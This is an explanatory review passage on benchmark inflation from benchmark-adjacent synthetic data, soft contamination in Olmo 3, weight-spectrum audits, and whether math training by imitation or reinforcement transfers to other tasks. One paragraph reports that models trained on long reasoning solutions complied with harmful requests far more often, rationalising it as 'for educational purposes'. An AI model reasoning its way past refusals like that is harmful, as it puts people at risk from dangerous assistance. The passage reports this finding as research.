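### Problems written in a benchmark's style

A filter can only find text already on the web, but a developer can have a language model write any amount of material like GSM8K. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) calls training on such benchmark-adjacent data "benchmaxxing". It compares this with training on the test set itself, under controlled conditions and using models of several sizes.

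The comparison needs a measure that ignores real improvement. Their Inflation Score uses a held-out set of problems that calls on the same capability as the benchmark, and measures how much the added data widen the gap between the two:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Here B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the added data, and 0 the model trained without it. Suppose the model without the added data scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the held-out set, while the model with it scores 70% and 55%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13, which is the part of the 20-point benchmark gain that did not carry over to new problems. The score subtracts the original gap because the held-out problems may be a little harder.

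Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on data that resembles a benchmark can inflate a model's score as much as training directly on the test set. So knowing that a developer kept the test questions out of its training data may not help much in judging whether the score is inflated.

Thankaraj and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to reason about word problems or only to handle ones that look like GSM8K's. They made Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. For instance, a problem about a baker who makes 24 rolls, sells a third of them and packs the rest in boxes of four might become one about a plant that makes 24 valves, ships a third and crates the rest in fours. The arithmetic in both is 24 − 8 = 16 and 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so a model that had learned to work out what the numbers stand for should do about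 equally well on either. The models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which they take as a sign of shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

A test like this probably understates the problem. A model may have learned the most common sequences of operations in GSM8K, such as "subtract, then divide", and Factory-GSM keeps those sequences. The experiments in *CleanScore* (2026) provide some evidence of a related effect, because training on a leaked question raised accuracy on paraphrases of it as well as on the original wording. An audit that compares originals with rewrites therefore misses the inflation that both versions share, and finding no difference is only weak evidence that a score isn't inflated.

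### Why decontamination misses this material

Developers now look for more than exact copies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two Nvidia models, describes how the company checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Nvidia searched for similar text, then judged which category each match belonged to. It counted direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods as contamination, and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. These matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. But it counted "style overlap" as benign, so examples that merely resembled a benchmark's questions stayed in.

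That was sensible, because removing everything that resembles a mathematics question would leave a model unable to do mathematics. But it means that even carefully checked data still contains practice material similar to the benchmark. The correction in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has the same limit. It gives no credit for questions that a model can reproduce, which lowers the scores of the four base models by 1.3 to 16.6 points on average, but it would not lower the score of a model trained on thousands of similar problems.

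Paraphrases are also much more common than exact copies. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts with the same content as a test question in different words. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another program that does this. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and it found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems in a set from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

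A high rate for MBPP is unsurprising, because thousands of programmers have independently written code for tasks like flattening a list. It matters more how much such duplicates raise scores, and on which tests. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR's 250 murder mysteries, which had no duplicates in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. They generated new versions of half of the mysteries and fine-tuned the model on them, with reasoning written by a stronger model. Afterwards, accuracy was 85.8% on the mysteries whose duplicates the model had seen, and on the unseen half it rose from 66.0% to 86.2%. On True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, accuracy went from 28.3% to 29.3%, a change well within the margin of error.

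So a held-out test drawn from the same benchmark would not have detected the problem. An Inflation Score would be about zero with the unseen mysteries as the held-out set, because both halves improved equally, and about 19 points with True Detective instead. The second figure is only illustrative, since True Detective is much harder than MuSR and the formula requires a matched set, but it shows how much the choice of held-out problems can affect the score.

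The effect persisted with a more realistic share of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 5% of a clean set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR problems, and accuracy on the unseen half was 11.4 points higher than with the clean set. They found similar gains in two Qwen models. However, they based the 5% on the frequency of duplicates for MBPP, which is probably too high for MuSR because nobody would reinvent its elaborate murder mysteries by accident.

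Olmo 3's developers had also tried to remove test questions from their data, but some exact copies remained. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous stage, where the researchers found no duplicates, so the larger improvement must have another explanation.

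Better tools for detecting resemblance might help. Thankaraj and colleagues compared embeddings with gradient similarity, which compares examples by their effect on the model instead of their meaning. The gradient for a training example is the list of small changes to the model's connections that would reduce its error on that example. If a synthetic problem and a benchmark question require nearly the same changes, then training on one is much like training on the other, even if they are worded differently. Gradient similarity detected benchmark-specific training better than embeddings did, though imperfectly.

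*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) gives another reason to doubt embeddings, or a reason to doubt that resemblance matters so much. The paper took Qwen-generated text that had raised GSM8K scores when used for training, and split it by its embedding similarity to GSM8K questions. Models trained on either part improved almost equally. The text may have taught something general that helps with word problems, or it may have exercised the same skills as GSM8K in a way that embeddings can't detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a benchmark score can rise without training on text that looks like the benchmark.

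For most released models, nobody outside the company can apply any of this to the training data. Thankaraj and colleagues audited 46 models with public weights and found patterns similar to those in their experiments, which suggests that benchmaxxing is fairly common. But this evidence is weaker than the experiments, because outsiders have no copy of each model trained without the suspect data to compare it with.

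### Looking for narrow training in the weights

If concentrated data leave a mark on a model's internal connections, an auditor could look for it. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find one. They use "benchmark shadow" for a gain on targeted tests without a proportional gain in broader ability, and they suspect that narrow data cause it even when no test questions have leaked.

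The researchers trained a small model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens under four conditions. The baseline used diverse data with duplicates removed. A control used the same data but kept the learning rate high instead of lowering it gradually. In the repetition condition, the researchers showed the model a random tenth of the first half of the data ten times and discarded the rest of that half. In the rewriting condition, a larger model rewrote the first half into more common forms, turning ordinary prose into very simple words and computer programs into JavaScript. In both of these conditions, the researchers used the baseline's diverse data for the second half of training to see whether the model recovered.

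The main measure is an exponent, α, calculated for each weight matrix, a large table of connection strengths that a layer of the model uses to transform its input. A matrix amplifies its input more in some directions than in others. In a random matrix, the amounts of amplification fall within a limited band, and training pushes some of them far above the rest. The exponent describes how quickly the number of directions falls off as the amplification increases. A low α means that a few directions dominate, which can be a sign of overfitting, and a high α suggests that the matrix has learned little structure. By convention, values from 2 to 6 are healthy. The table shows the percentage of matrices in that range at several points in training. The switch back to diverse data came at about step 36,000.

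| Training condition | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 72,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse data | 60.7 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Diverse data, high learning rate | 62.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| Repetition, then diverse data | 58.9 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Rewriting, then diverse data | 61.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |

At step 20,000, the model trained on repeated data was 1.8 points behind the baseline, and the model trained on rewritten data was 4.5 points behind. By the end of training, the repeated-data model had overtaken the baseline, but the rewritten-data model was still 1.4 points behind. Zou and colleagues conclude that a model can largely recover from repetition but that losing variety has a lasting effect, so the early data matter a great deal.

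These differences are very small. The model has 32 layers, and a design of this type has seven main matrices per layer, or 224 in total, which fits the percentages exactly. The final shortfall of 1.4 points is therefore three matrices, in what appears to be a single run of each condition. The change in learning rate moved 39 matrices, so a low percentage in a released model would be a much better reason to suspect an unusual learning rate than narrow data.

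Zou and colleagues put more weight on measurements of individual layers. The model trained on rewritten text kept irregular values of α in its deeper layers, particularly in the matrices that determine what information passes from one word to another. They also tracked effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a matrix makes substantial use of, and found sharper and more localised changes in this model than in the baseline. These measures separate the data conditions from the learning-rate control better than the overall percentage does. But the repetition model still showed marked swings in effective rank at the end of training, so its recovery was less complete than the table suggests.

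Recovery from repeated data is consistent with other work. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes an experiment that added copies of a mathematics test to pretraining data. Further training on fresh text reduced the copies' effect on scores.

The experiment can't show that training on benchmark-aligned data has these effects, because none of the conditions contained any such data. The researchers acknowledge that repetition and rewriting are stand-ins for two things that benchmark-focused developers may do. The rewriting is a particularly loose stand-in, because the larger model was told to copy exercises unchanged, and exercises are the part of the data most like an exam. Zou and colleagues also give no benchmark scores for the four models, so nobody can tell whether the concentrated data raised any score or whether the irregular matrices did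 any harm.

In a separate experiment, they removed duplicated instructions from the training data of a model that handles both images and text, and this time they reported scores. Average scores improved in four of five groups of benchmarks, yet the share of matrices with α in the healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, which is a reason not to read too much into α.

Their comparison of released models is at best weak evidence that shallow training produces narrow skill. AndesVL-4B, which reads images as well as text, matches or slightly beats a Qwen model of the same size at reading charts and documents, but scores 27.1% on the mathematics benchmark MathVision, where the Qwen model scores 51.6%. AndesVL had changed only modestly from the base model that both were built on, while much of the Qwen model no longer resembled it. But a third model, InternVL3.5-4B, had changed about as little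 as AndesVL and scored 54.4% on MathVision. The three also differ in data, training time and design, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

### Why narrow data leave broad patterns unlearned

Zou and colleagues hypothesize that concentrated data favour shortcuts over broader learning. The arithmetic of training gives some reason to expect this. When a model predicts a word, its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Training raises the internal score for that word by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so by then the model learns almost nothing more from the example. This is true whether the model reached 0.99 by understanding the problem or by a trick.

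In a made-up example, a model can answer word problems with a trick: if the question contains the word "each", multiply the two numbers. The trick gives the right answer for 90% of the problems in a narrow dataset and 20% of those in a varied one. Working out what the numbers refer to always gives the right answer but is harder to learn, so the model learns the trick first. After that, the better method can reduce the model's error on only 10% of the narrow problems, compared with 80% of the varied ones, so training on the narrow data pushes the model less strongly towards the better method. The model may still learn it eventually, and the example leaves out how hard each method is to represent.

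Benchmarks often contain shortcuts. shash42 notes that a model can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, which is meant to test image understanding, without seeing the images. A model trained towards a high score can learn a shortcut that its developers don't know about, because optimisation tends to find the simplest way to reach that score.

The BETR model that did badly on MMLU probably did so because it was trained on fewer documents containing the relevant facts, not because it had learned a shortcut. Under a fixed budget, every page chosen for WinoGrande displaced some other page. Factory-GSM is better evidence for shortcuts, since its problems need no knowledge or arithmetic beyond what GSM8K already requires.

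*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* may offer the most direct evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MBPP problems, either as exact copies or as duplicates with different wording and code. Exact copies raised accuracy on the practised problems from 46.4% to 63.0% but left it at 48.8% on the others. With reworded duplicates, accuracy rose less on the practised problems, to 55.1%, but reached 53.6% on the others. The duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. A model can easily lower its loss on exact copies by memorising them. Memorising works less well when the wording and code vary, and the model then seems to have learned something more useful about programming.

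This case is limited evidence because the gain on HumanEval is only about twice its standard error and surprised the researchers. The other two benchmarks they tried showed different patterns. With MuSR, exact copies helped on unseen mysteries as much as new versions did, and neither helped on True Detective. With ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles hardly helped at all, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score from 36.9% to 28.4%. Variety seems to encourage broader learning in some cases, but no one has a rule for how much variety, or what kind, is enough.

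Some people doubt that this matters in practice, because if developers can include every common task in the training data, a model need not generalise far beyond those tasks, and most customers would never notice if it couldn't. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection and ask only that developers say when a score reflects this sort of coverage. The BETR results give the objection some support, since scores on untargeted benchmarks kept improving as the researchers added targets. But someone with an unusual task can't tell from scores on common ones how well the model will perform on it.

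The trade-off may also ease as models grow. With little training compute, the Apple researchers got the best Core scores by keeping only the 3% of text most similar to the benchmarks. Keeping 10% was better at around 10²² FLOPs, and they predict that 30% would be best beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend as F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is training compute in FLOPs. So even a developer who cares only about these ten benchmarks should train a larger model on more varied text. The formula reaches 100%, meaning no filtering, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but this is an extrapolation to several hundred times the compute of the largest model they trained.

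## Training on mathematics alone, by imitation and by reinforcement

Developers like to train reasoning models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. If this training teaches a model to reason, the model should also improve at programming, science and planning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such improvement in more than 20 public models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They then trained one model on the same mathematics questions in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of written solutions) and by reinforcement learning.

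### The public models

Huan and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. For each group g they calculated the average relative gain over the model's starting point:

ΔR(g) = average over the benchmarks in g of (new score − old score) ÷ old score

Their Transferability Index compares this gain with the gain in mathematics:

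TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) ÷ ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the relative gain on the other tasks was half as large as in mathematics. If the model improved at mathematics, a negative index means that it got worse at the other tasks.

All nine of the imitation-trained models listed had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained by reinforcement had a positive index. The difference was less clear on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine imitation models also had a positive index and one reinforcement model, SimpleRL-7B, scored lower than those eight.

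The comparison is seriously confounded because seven of the nine imitation models started from versions their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement models started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more of that ability to lose. The models also differed in size and training data, so the audit couldn't replace an experiment, though it gave good reason to run one.

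### The same questions, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions for the imitation training, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. In the main version, the solutions included the long "thinking" text that the larger model produces before it answers.

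The reinforcement method, GRPO, had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded each one based on whether its final answer was correct. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If four of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and training favours none of them, so the model learns only from problems it can already solve some of the time.

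The table gives the results as percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
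| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 3.7-point gap between the two trained models is about one problem. The models look equally good in the first three rows, but the reinforcement model solved nearly twice as many programming problems and was 28 points ahead at following instructions.

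When training makes a model lose abilities it had before, researchers call this forgetting. But some of these losses may come from the format of the model's answers more than from a loss of ability. HaluEval questions call for a yes or a no, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 2.3% must mean that most of the answers were unusable, perhaps because the model kept writing out its thinking instead of giving the one word the scoring program required. That would still be a nuisance to a user, but it would be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

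Imitation also transferred to some tasks. It raised the GPQA score by 13 points, nearly as much as reinforcement did. When the researchers trained the model on solutions without the thinking text, it scored only 16.0% on AIME24, and its IFEval score fell to 41.4%.

The two methods differed in more than where the solutions came from. The learning rate was 50 times higher for imitation, which is a normal difference between these methods but may have caused some of the forgetting. Reinforcement also took far more computation, because 140 steps with 512 problems each and 16 attempts per problem required about 1.1 million attempts.

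### How one low score can dominate the index

The reinforcement model's index on non-reasoning tasks is 29.3. This is its average relative gain on those tasks, 51.6%, divided by its average gain on the four mathematics benchmarks, 175.9%, and multiplied by 100. The gains on the non-reasoning tasks were 182% on CoQA, 9.3% on MC-TACO, 1.2% on IFEval and 14.0% on HaluEval. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%, and without CoQA it would be 4.6.

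ACPBench distorts the results for other reasoning even more. A rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on that benchmark is a relative gain of 511%, while the reinforcement model's gain on programming was 37%. Huan and colleagues report indices of 68.6 for imitation and 79.6 for reinforcement, but the scores in their table give about 86 and 84, which puts imitation slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the indices are about 0 for imitation and 15 for reinforcement.

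The low starting score is suspect because guessing on a multiple-choice test would normally score higher than 10.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3%. Reinforcement learning on nearly the same mathematics problems raised its score to 66.1%, close to Huan and colleagues' final score. So the real improvement in planning was probably nearer 12 points than 55, with the rest coming from learning to present an answer properly.

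Other experiments have the same problem. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not put its answers in the required format. Training by imitation taught it the format, and the paper attributes the real transfer to the later reinforcement stage.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index. The model trained without thinking text improved so little at mathematics that its index for other reasoning was 741.5, the highest in the experiment. The separate benchmark scores are a much better guide.

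### Why imitation may cause more forgetting

In imitation, the model is trained to reproduce every word of another model's solution, including words it would hardly ever have chosen itself. Those unlikely words have the strongest effect on training, as explained in the previous section, so the model has to learn the other model's writing habits along with its mathematics. In reinforcement, the model writes all the text itself, so training mostly changes how often it produces solutions it could already produce.

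Huan and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. This compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word w:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ Q(w))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gave two words equal chances before training and gives them 90% and 10% afterwards. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. A change from equal chances to 70% and 30% gives about 0.08.

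These happen to be close to the measured values on MATH-500, which were 0.372 for imitation without thinking text and 0.084 for reinforcement. On IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics, they were 0.283 and 0.019. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email and checked which words in each reply the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 such words in the reinforcement model's reply and 158 in the imitation model's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The imitation model probably wrote a longer reply, so the raw counts overstate the difference.

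Their other measure, representation shift, is how far training moves the model's internal representations of text. As a model reads text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists vary most. The shift is the distance between the lists' average positions along those directions before and after training.

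| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without thinking text | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Imitation with thinking text | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement shifted the model's representations least in every column, but representation shift is at best a weak explanation for forgetting. On non-reasoning tasks, reinforcement shifted them almost as far as imitation with thinking text did, yet the model trained by reinforcement improved on all four benchmarks while the one trained by imitation got worse on all four. Among the public models, LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B started from the same model and had the same shift of 7.5 on these tasks, but their transfer indices were −6.7 and −36.8.

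KL divergence has better support as a predictor of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much it forgot. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a network had to name any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different solutions were correct. Networks trained by reinforcement and by imitation forgot the same amount for a given divergence. If this holds for large models, reinforcement causes less forgetting only because it tends to find a solution close to the starting model, and imitation should do as well when the example answers are close to what the model would have written.

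*Retaining by Doing* (2025) complicates this explanation. It treats the two methods as reducing KL divergence from an ideal model in opposite directions. Imitation penalises a model for leaving out things the ideal model would write, while reinforcement penalises it for writing things the ideal model would not. In the experiments, models trained by reinforcement forgot less than those trained by imitation, although one might expect them to forget more, because a model can satisfy reinforcement by concentrating on a single kind of answer. Simulations with simple bell curves suggested that imitation can preserve more when the starting distribution has one peak, but that reinforcement does better when it has several, which is probably closer to a real language model.

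Cheng and colleagues have more direct evidence that reinforcement mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They compared the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy missing from the earlier 16, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used it.

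They also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Reinforcement had raised the success rate of a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 25. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, reinforcement raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting alone could cause changes in either direction, so this increase doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability.

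### Longer and better imitation

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the idea that imitation is the problem, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model showed a large gain in mathematics and limited gains or losses elsewhere, much as Huan and colleagues had found. But when they trained for eight passes, scores on many of the other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they had started.

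The model's response length followed a similar course. Early in training, the model wrote very long solutions and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its solutions became shorter and more accurate. Huan and colleagues stopped training after 1.5 passes, so they may have tested their model during the dip.

Ren and colleagues also changed the training data. These are final scores, in percent, after eight passes.

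| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the thinking text | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown game, long solutions | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The last row shows the results of training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The game requires no knowledge beyond arithmetic, yet imitating solutions to it nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and raised its scores in programming and science. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the procedures in the solutions, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Few kinds of training could be narrower, so this is some of the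 best evidence that narrow training can build broader ability.

But this transfer required a capable starting model. Training on Countdown raised the MATH500 score of another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, by less than a point. Even training on the long mathematics solutions only slightly raised or lowered the scores of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. That model seems to have learned to write at length without learning to reason better.

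After training on long solutions, the models also complied with harmful requests much more often. Ren and colleagues found thinking text that rationalised compliance, for example as being "for educational purposes", in 67% of responses to such requests, compared with 6% for the base model. They suggest that the habit of working around obstacles had carried over to refusals, which would be an unwelcome form of transfer.

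They also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, and imitation did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They didn't match the compute, so this doesn't show that imitation is the better method, but it suggests that the common slogan "imitation memorises and reinforcement generalises" is too simple. The quality of the solutions and the length of training matter just as much when developers tune coding models on recorded solutions.

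Cheng and colleagues came closest to replicating the original experiment. They used the same base model and 1.5 passes of imitation, and again found severe forgetting. Imitation lowered IFEval from 66.2% to 22.0% and LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 18.8%. The scores of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT fell even more widely when it imitated the same Qwen solutions, which fits the idea that a model forgets more when the example answers are less like its own.

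Reinforcement did worse in this replication than in the original. The Qwen model's IFEval score fell from 66.2% to 59.6% and its HaluEval score from 35.8% to 29.1%, whereas Huan and colleagues had found gains on both. Its AIME24 score reached only 33.1%, compared with 63.0% for imitation. Reinforcement still caused less forgetting overall than imitation, but it also taught the model much less mathematics, so this was not a fair comparison of the two methods.

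Some of the losses again seem to come from unusable answers. Both imitation models scored 0.0% on a science benchmark that limited responses to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the length allowed in training. A model that writes out long reasoning could easily reach that limit before it answers.

### Gains that did not reach law or finance

Even when reinforcement preserves a model's existing abilities, the gains may not extend to other subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public reinforcement-trained models with their starting versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects that the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others. The rise depends on two coding models whose starting versions scored only 0.5% and 5% on basic Python exercises. Without them, the average change in the trained subjects is slightly negative.

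Their controlled experiment is more informative. They made three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. They then used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects, with 40,000 problems each. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics | Programming | Other subjects |
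|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics improved the programming score but left the law score unchanged and lowered the finance score by 7 points. Hu and colleagues distinguish structured subjects, where a solution follows definite logical steps, from unstructured ones, which call for interpretation and wider knowledge. They argue that gains in one structured subject carry over to other structured subjects but not to unstructured ones.

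FinBench is weaker evidence for this than it seems. All three kinds of training lowered the score, and the copy trained on other subjects lost the most, so the drop is little evidence about the effect of mathematics in particular. The PubMedQA score also rose slightly after mathematics training. The unchanged score in law is more convincing evidence.

Huan and colleagues mostly tested different tasks, so their results contradict this less than they first appear to. Both groups found that mathematics training raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They also roughly agree on tests that depend heavily on facts, since Huan and colleagues' best model gained less than 3 points on healthcare exams. Mathematics problems contain no case law or pharmacology, so a model has no obvious way to learn either from them. Huan and colleagues' broader gains were on tasks like answering questions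 about a passage, where a base model can improve a lot just by learning to give a clear answer.

The starting models differed too. Huan and colleagues used a larger base model, and its AIME24 score rose by 43 points. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned to reason at length, and its score rose by only 4. If a third of each improvement transferred to other subjects, scores there would rise by about 14 points in the first experiment but barely more than 1 in the second, and such a small rise would be hard to detect. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas their first model's had fallen by 1.8.

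As the first model trained from 100 to 1,200 steps, however, its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points and its average drop in other subjects grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points. It did not show the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found, though they trained a much larger model by imitation.

### What has to match for gains to transfer

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory that could fit both sets of results. In their simplified account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that, before training, a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, trial and error on 30% and quick recall on 20%, and that only the first two lead to right answers in mathematics. Reinforcement would eventually eliminate recall and raise algebra to 62.5% and trial and error to 37.5%, keeping the ratio between them. Imitating solutions that use only trial and error would eliminate both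 recall and algebra.

The model then applies these preferences to another task to the extent that it represents that task as similar to the training problems. This may help with a programming problem, but it would hurt on a legal question that depends on recall, even though the model still has the knowledge. Real models are much messier than this, but the theory gives a reason why the same training can help with one subject and harm another.

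*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) found a similar pattern within mathematics. It compared training on problems that shared a topic with the test problems to training on problems that shared a way of reasoning with them. Training on problems with the same way of reasoning gave better results in all 40 comparisons, across five base models, even though the same-topic problems were more similar to the test problems in wording and embeddings.

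Transfer also seems to be easier into mathematics than out of it. The copy that Hu and colleagues trained on other subjects made a statistically significant gain in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-based tests closest to its training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement in other subjects also raised a small Qwen model's mathematics scores, while its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on them. A higher mathematics score may therefore be one of the easier gains to produce and a poor basis for predicting gains in other subjects.

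## Coding models tuned for SWE-bench

Mathematics and law have little in common, so weak transfer between them is perhaps unsurprising. Programming tasks are much more alike, so a model that has learned to fix bugs in a large program should also be better at writing and completing parts of one. Researchers can test this because developers have tuned many models for one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and people often treat its scores as a measure of general coding ability.

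### How SWE-bench Verified works

Much of the world's shared software is kept in public projects on the website GitHub, where users report faults as "issues". A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of test problems made from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

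A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The second set, which passed both before and after the fix, checks whether the patch broke anything else. The model isn't shown the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

Some of the original problems were vague or had tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Of the 500 problems, 46% come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

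The projects average nearly 3,000 files, so developers usually run the model inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that lets the model search and edit files, run commands, and see the result of each action before choosing the next.

### Training on recorded repairs

Fine-tuning on a few hundred successful runs can raise a model's SWE-bench score substantially. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 practice problems from 11 Python projects outside SWE-bench. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of them in the OpenHands scaffold and kept 491 successful runs. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter coding model, on these runs raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 7.0% to 20.6%. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used the same approach with 3,321 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

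Both teams excluded the projects SWE-bench draws on from their training data, so leaked questions can't explain the gains. But the training problems had the same form as the benchmark's, so the models were still trained on the test task.

### The JetBrains study

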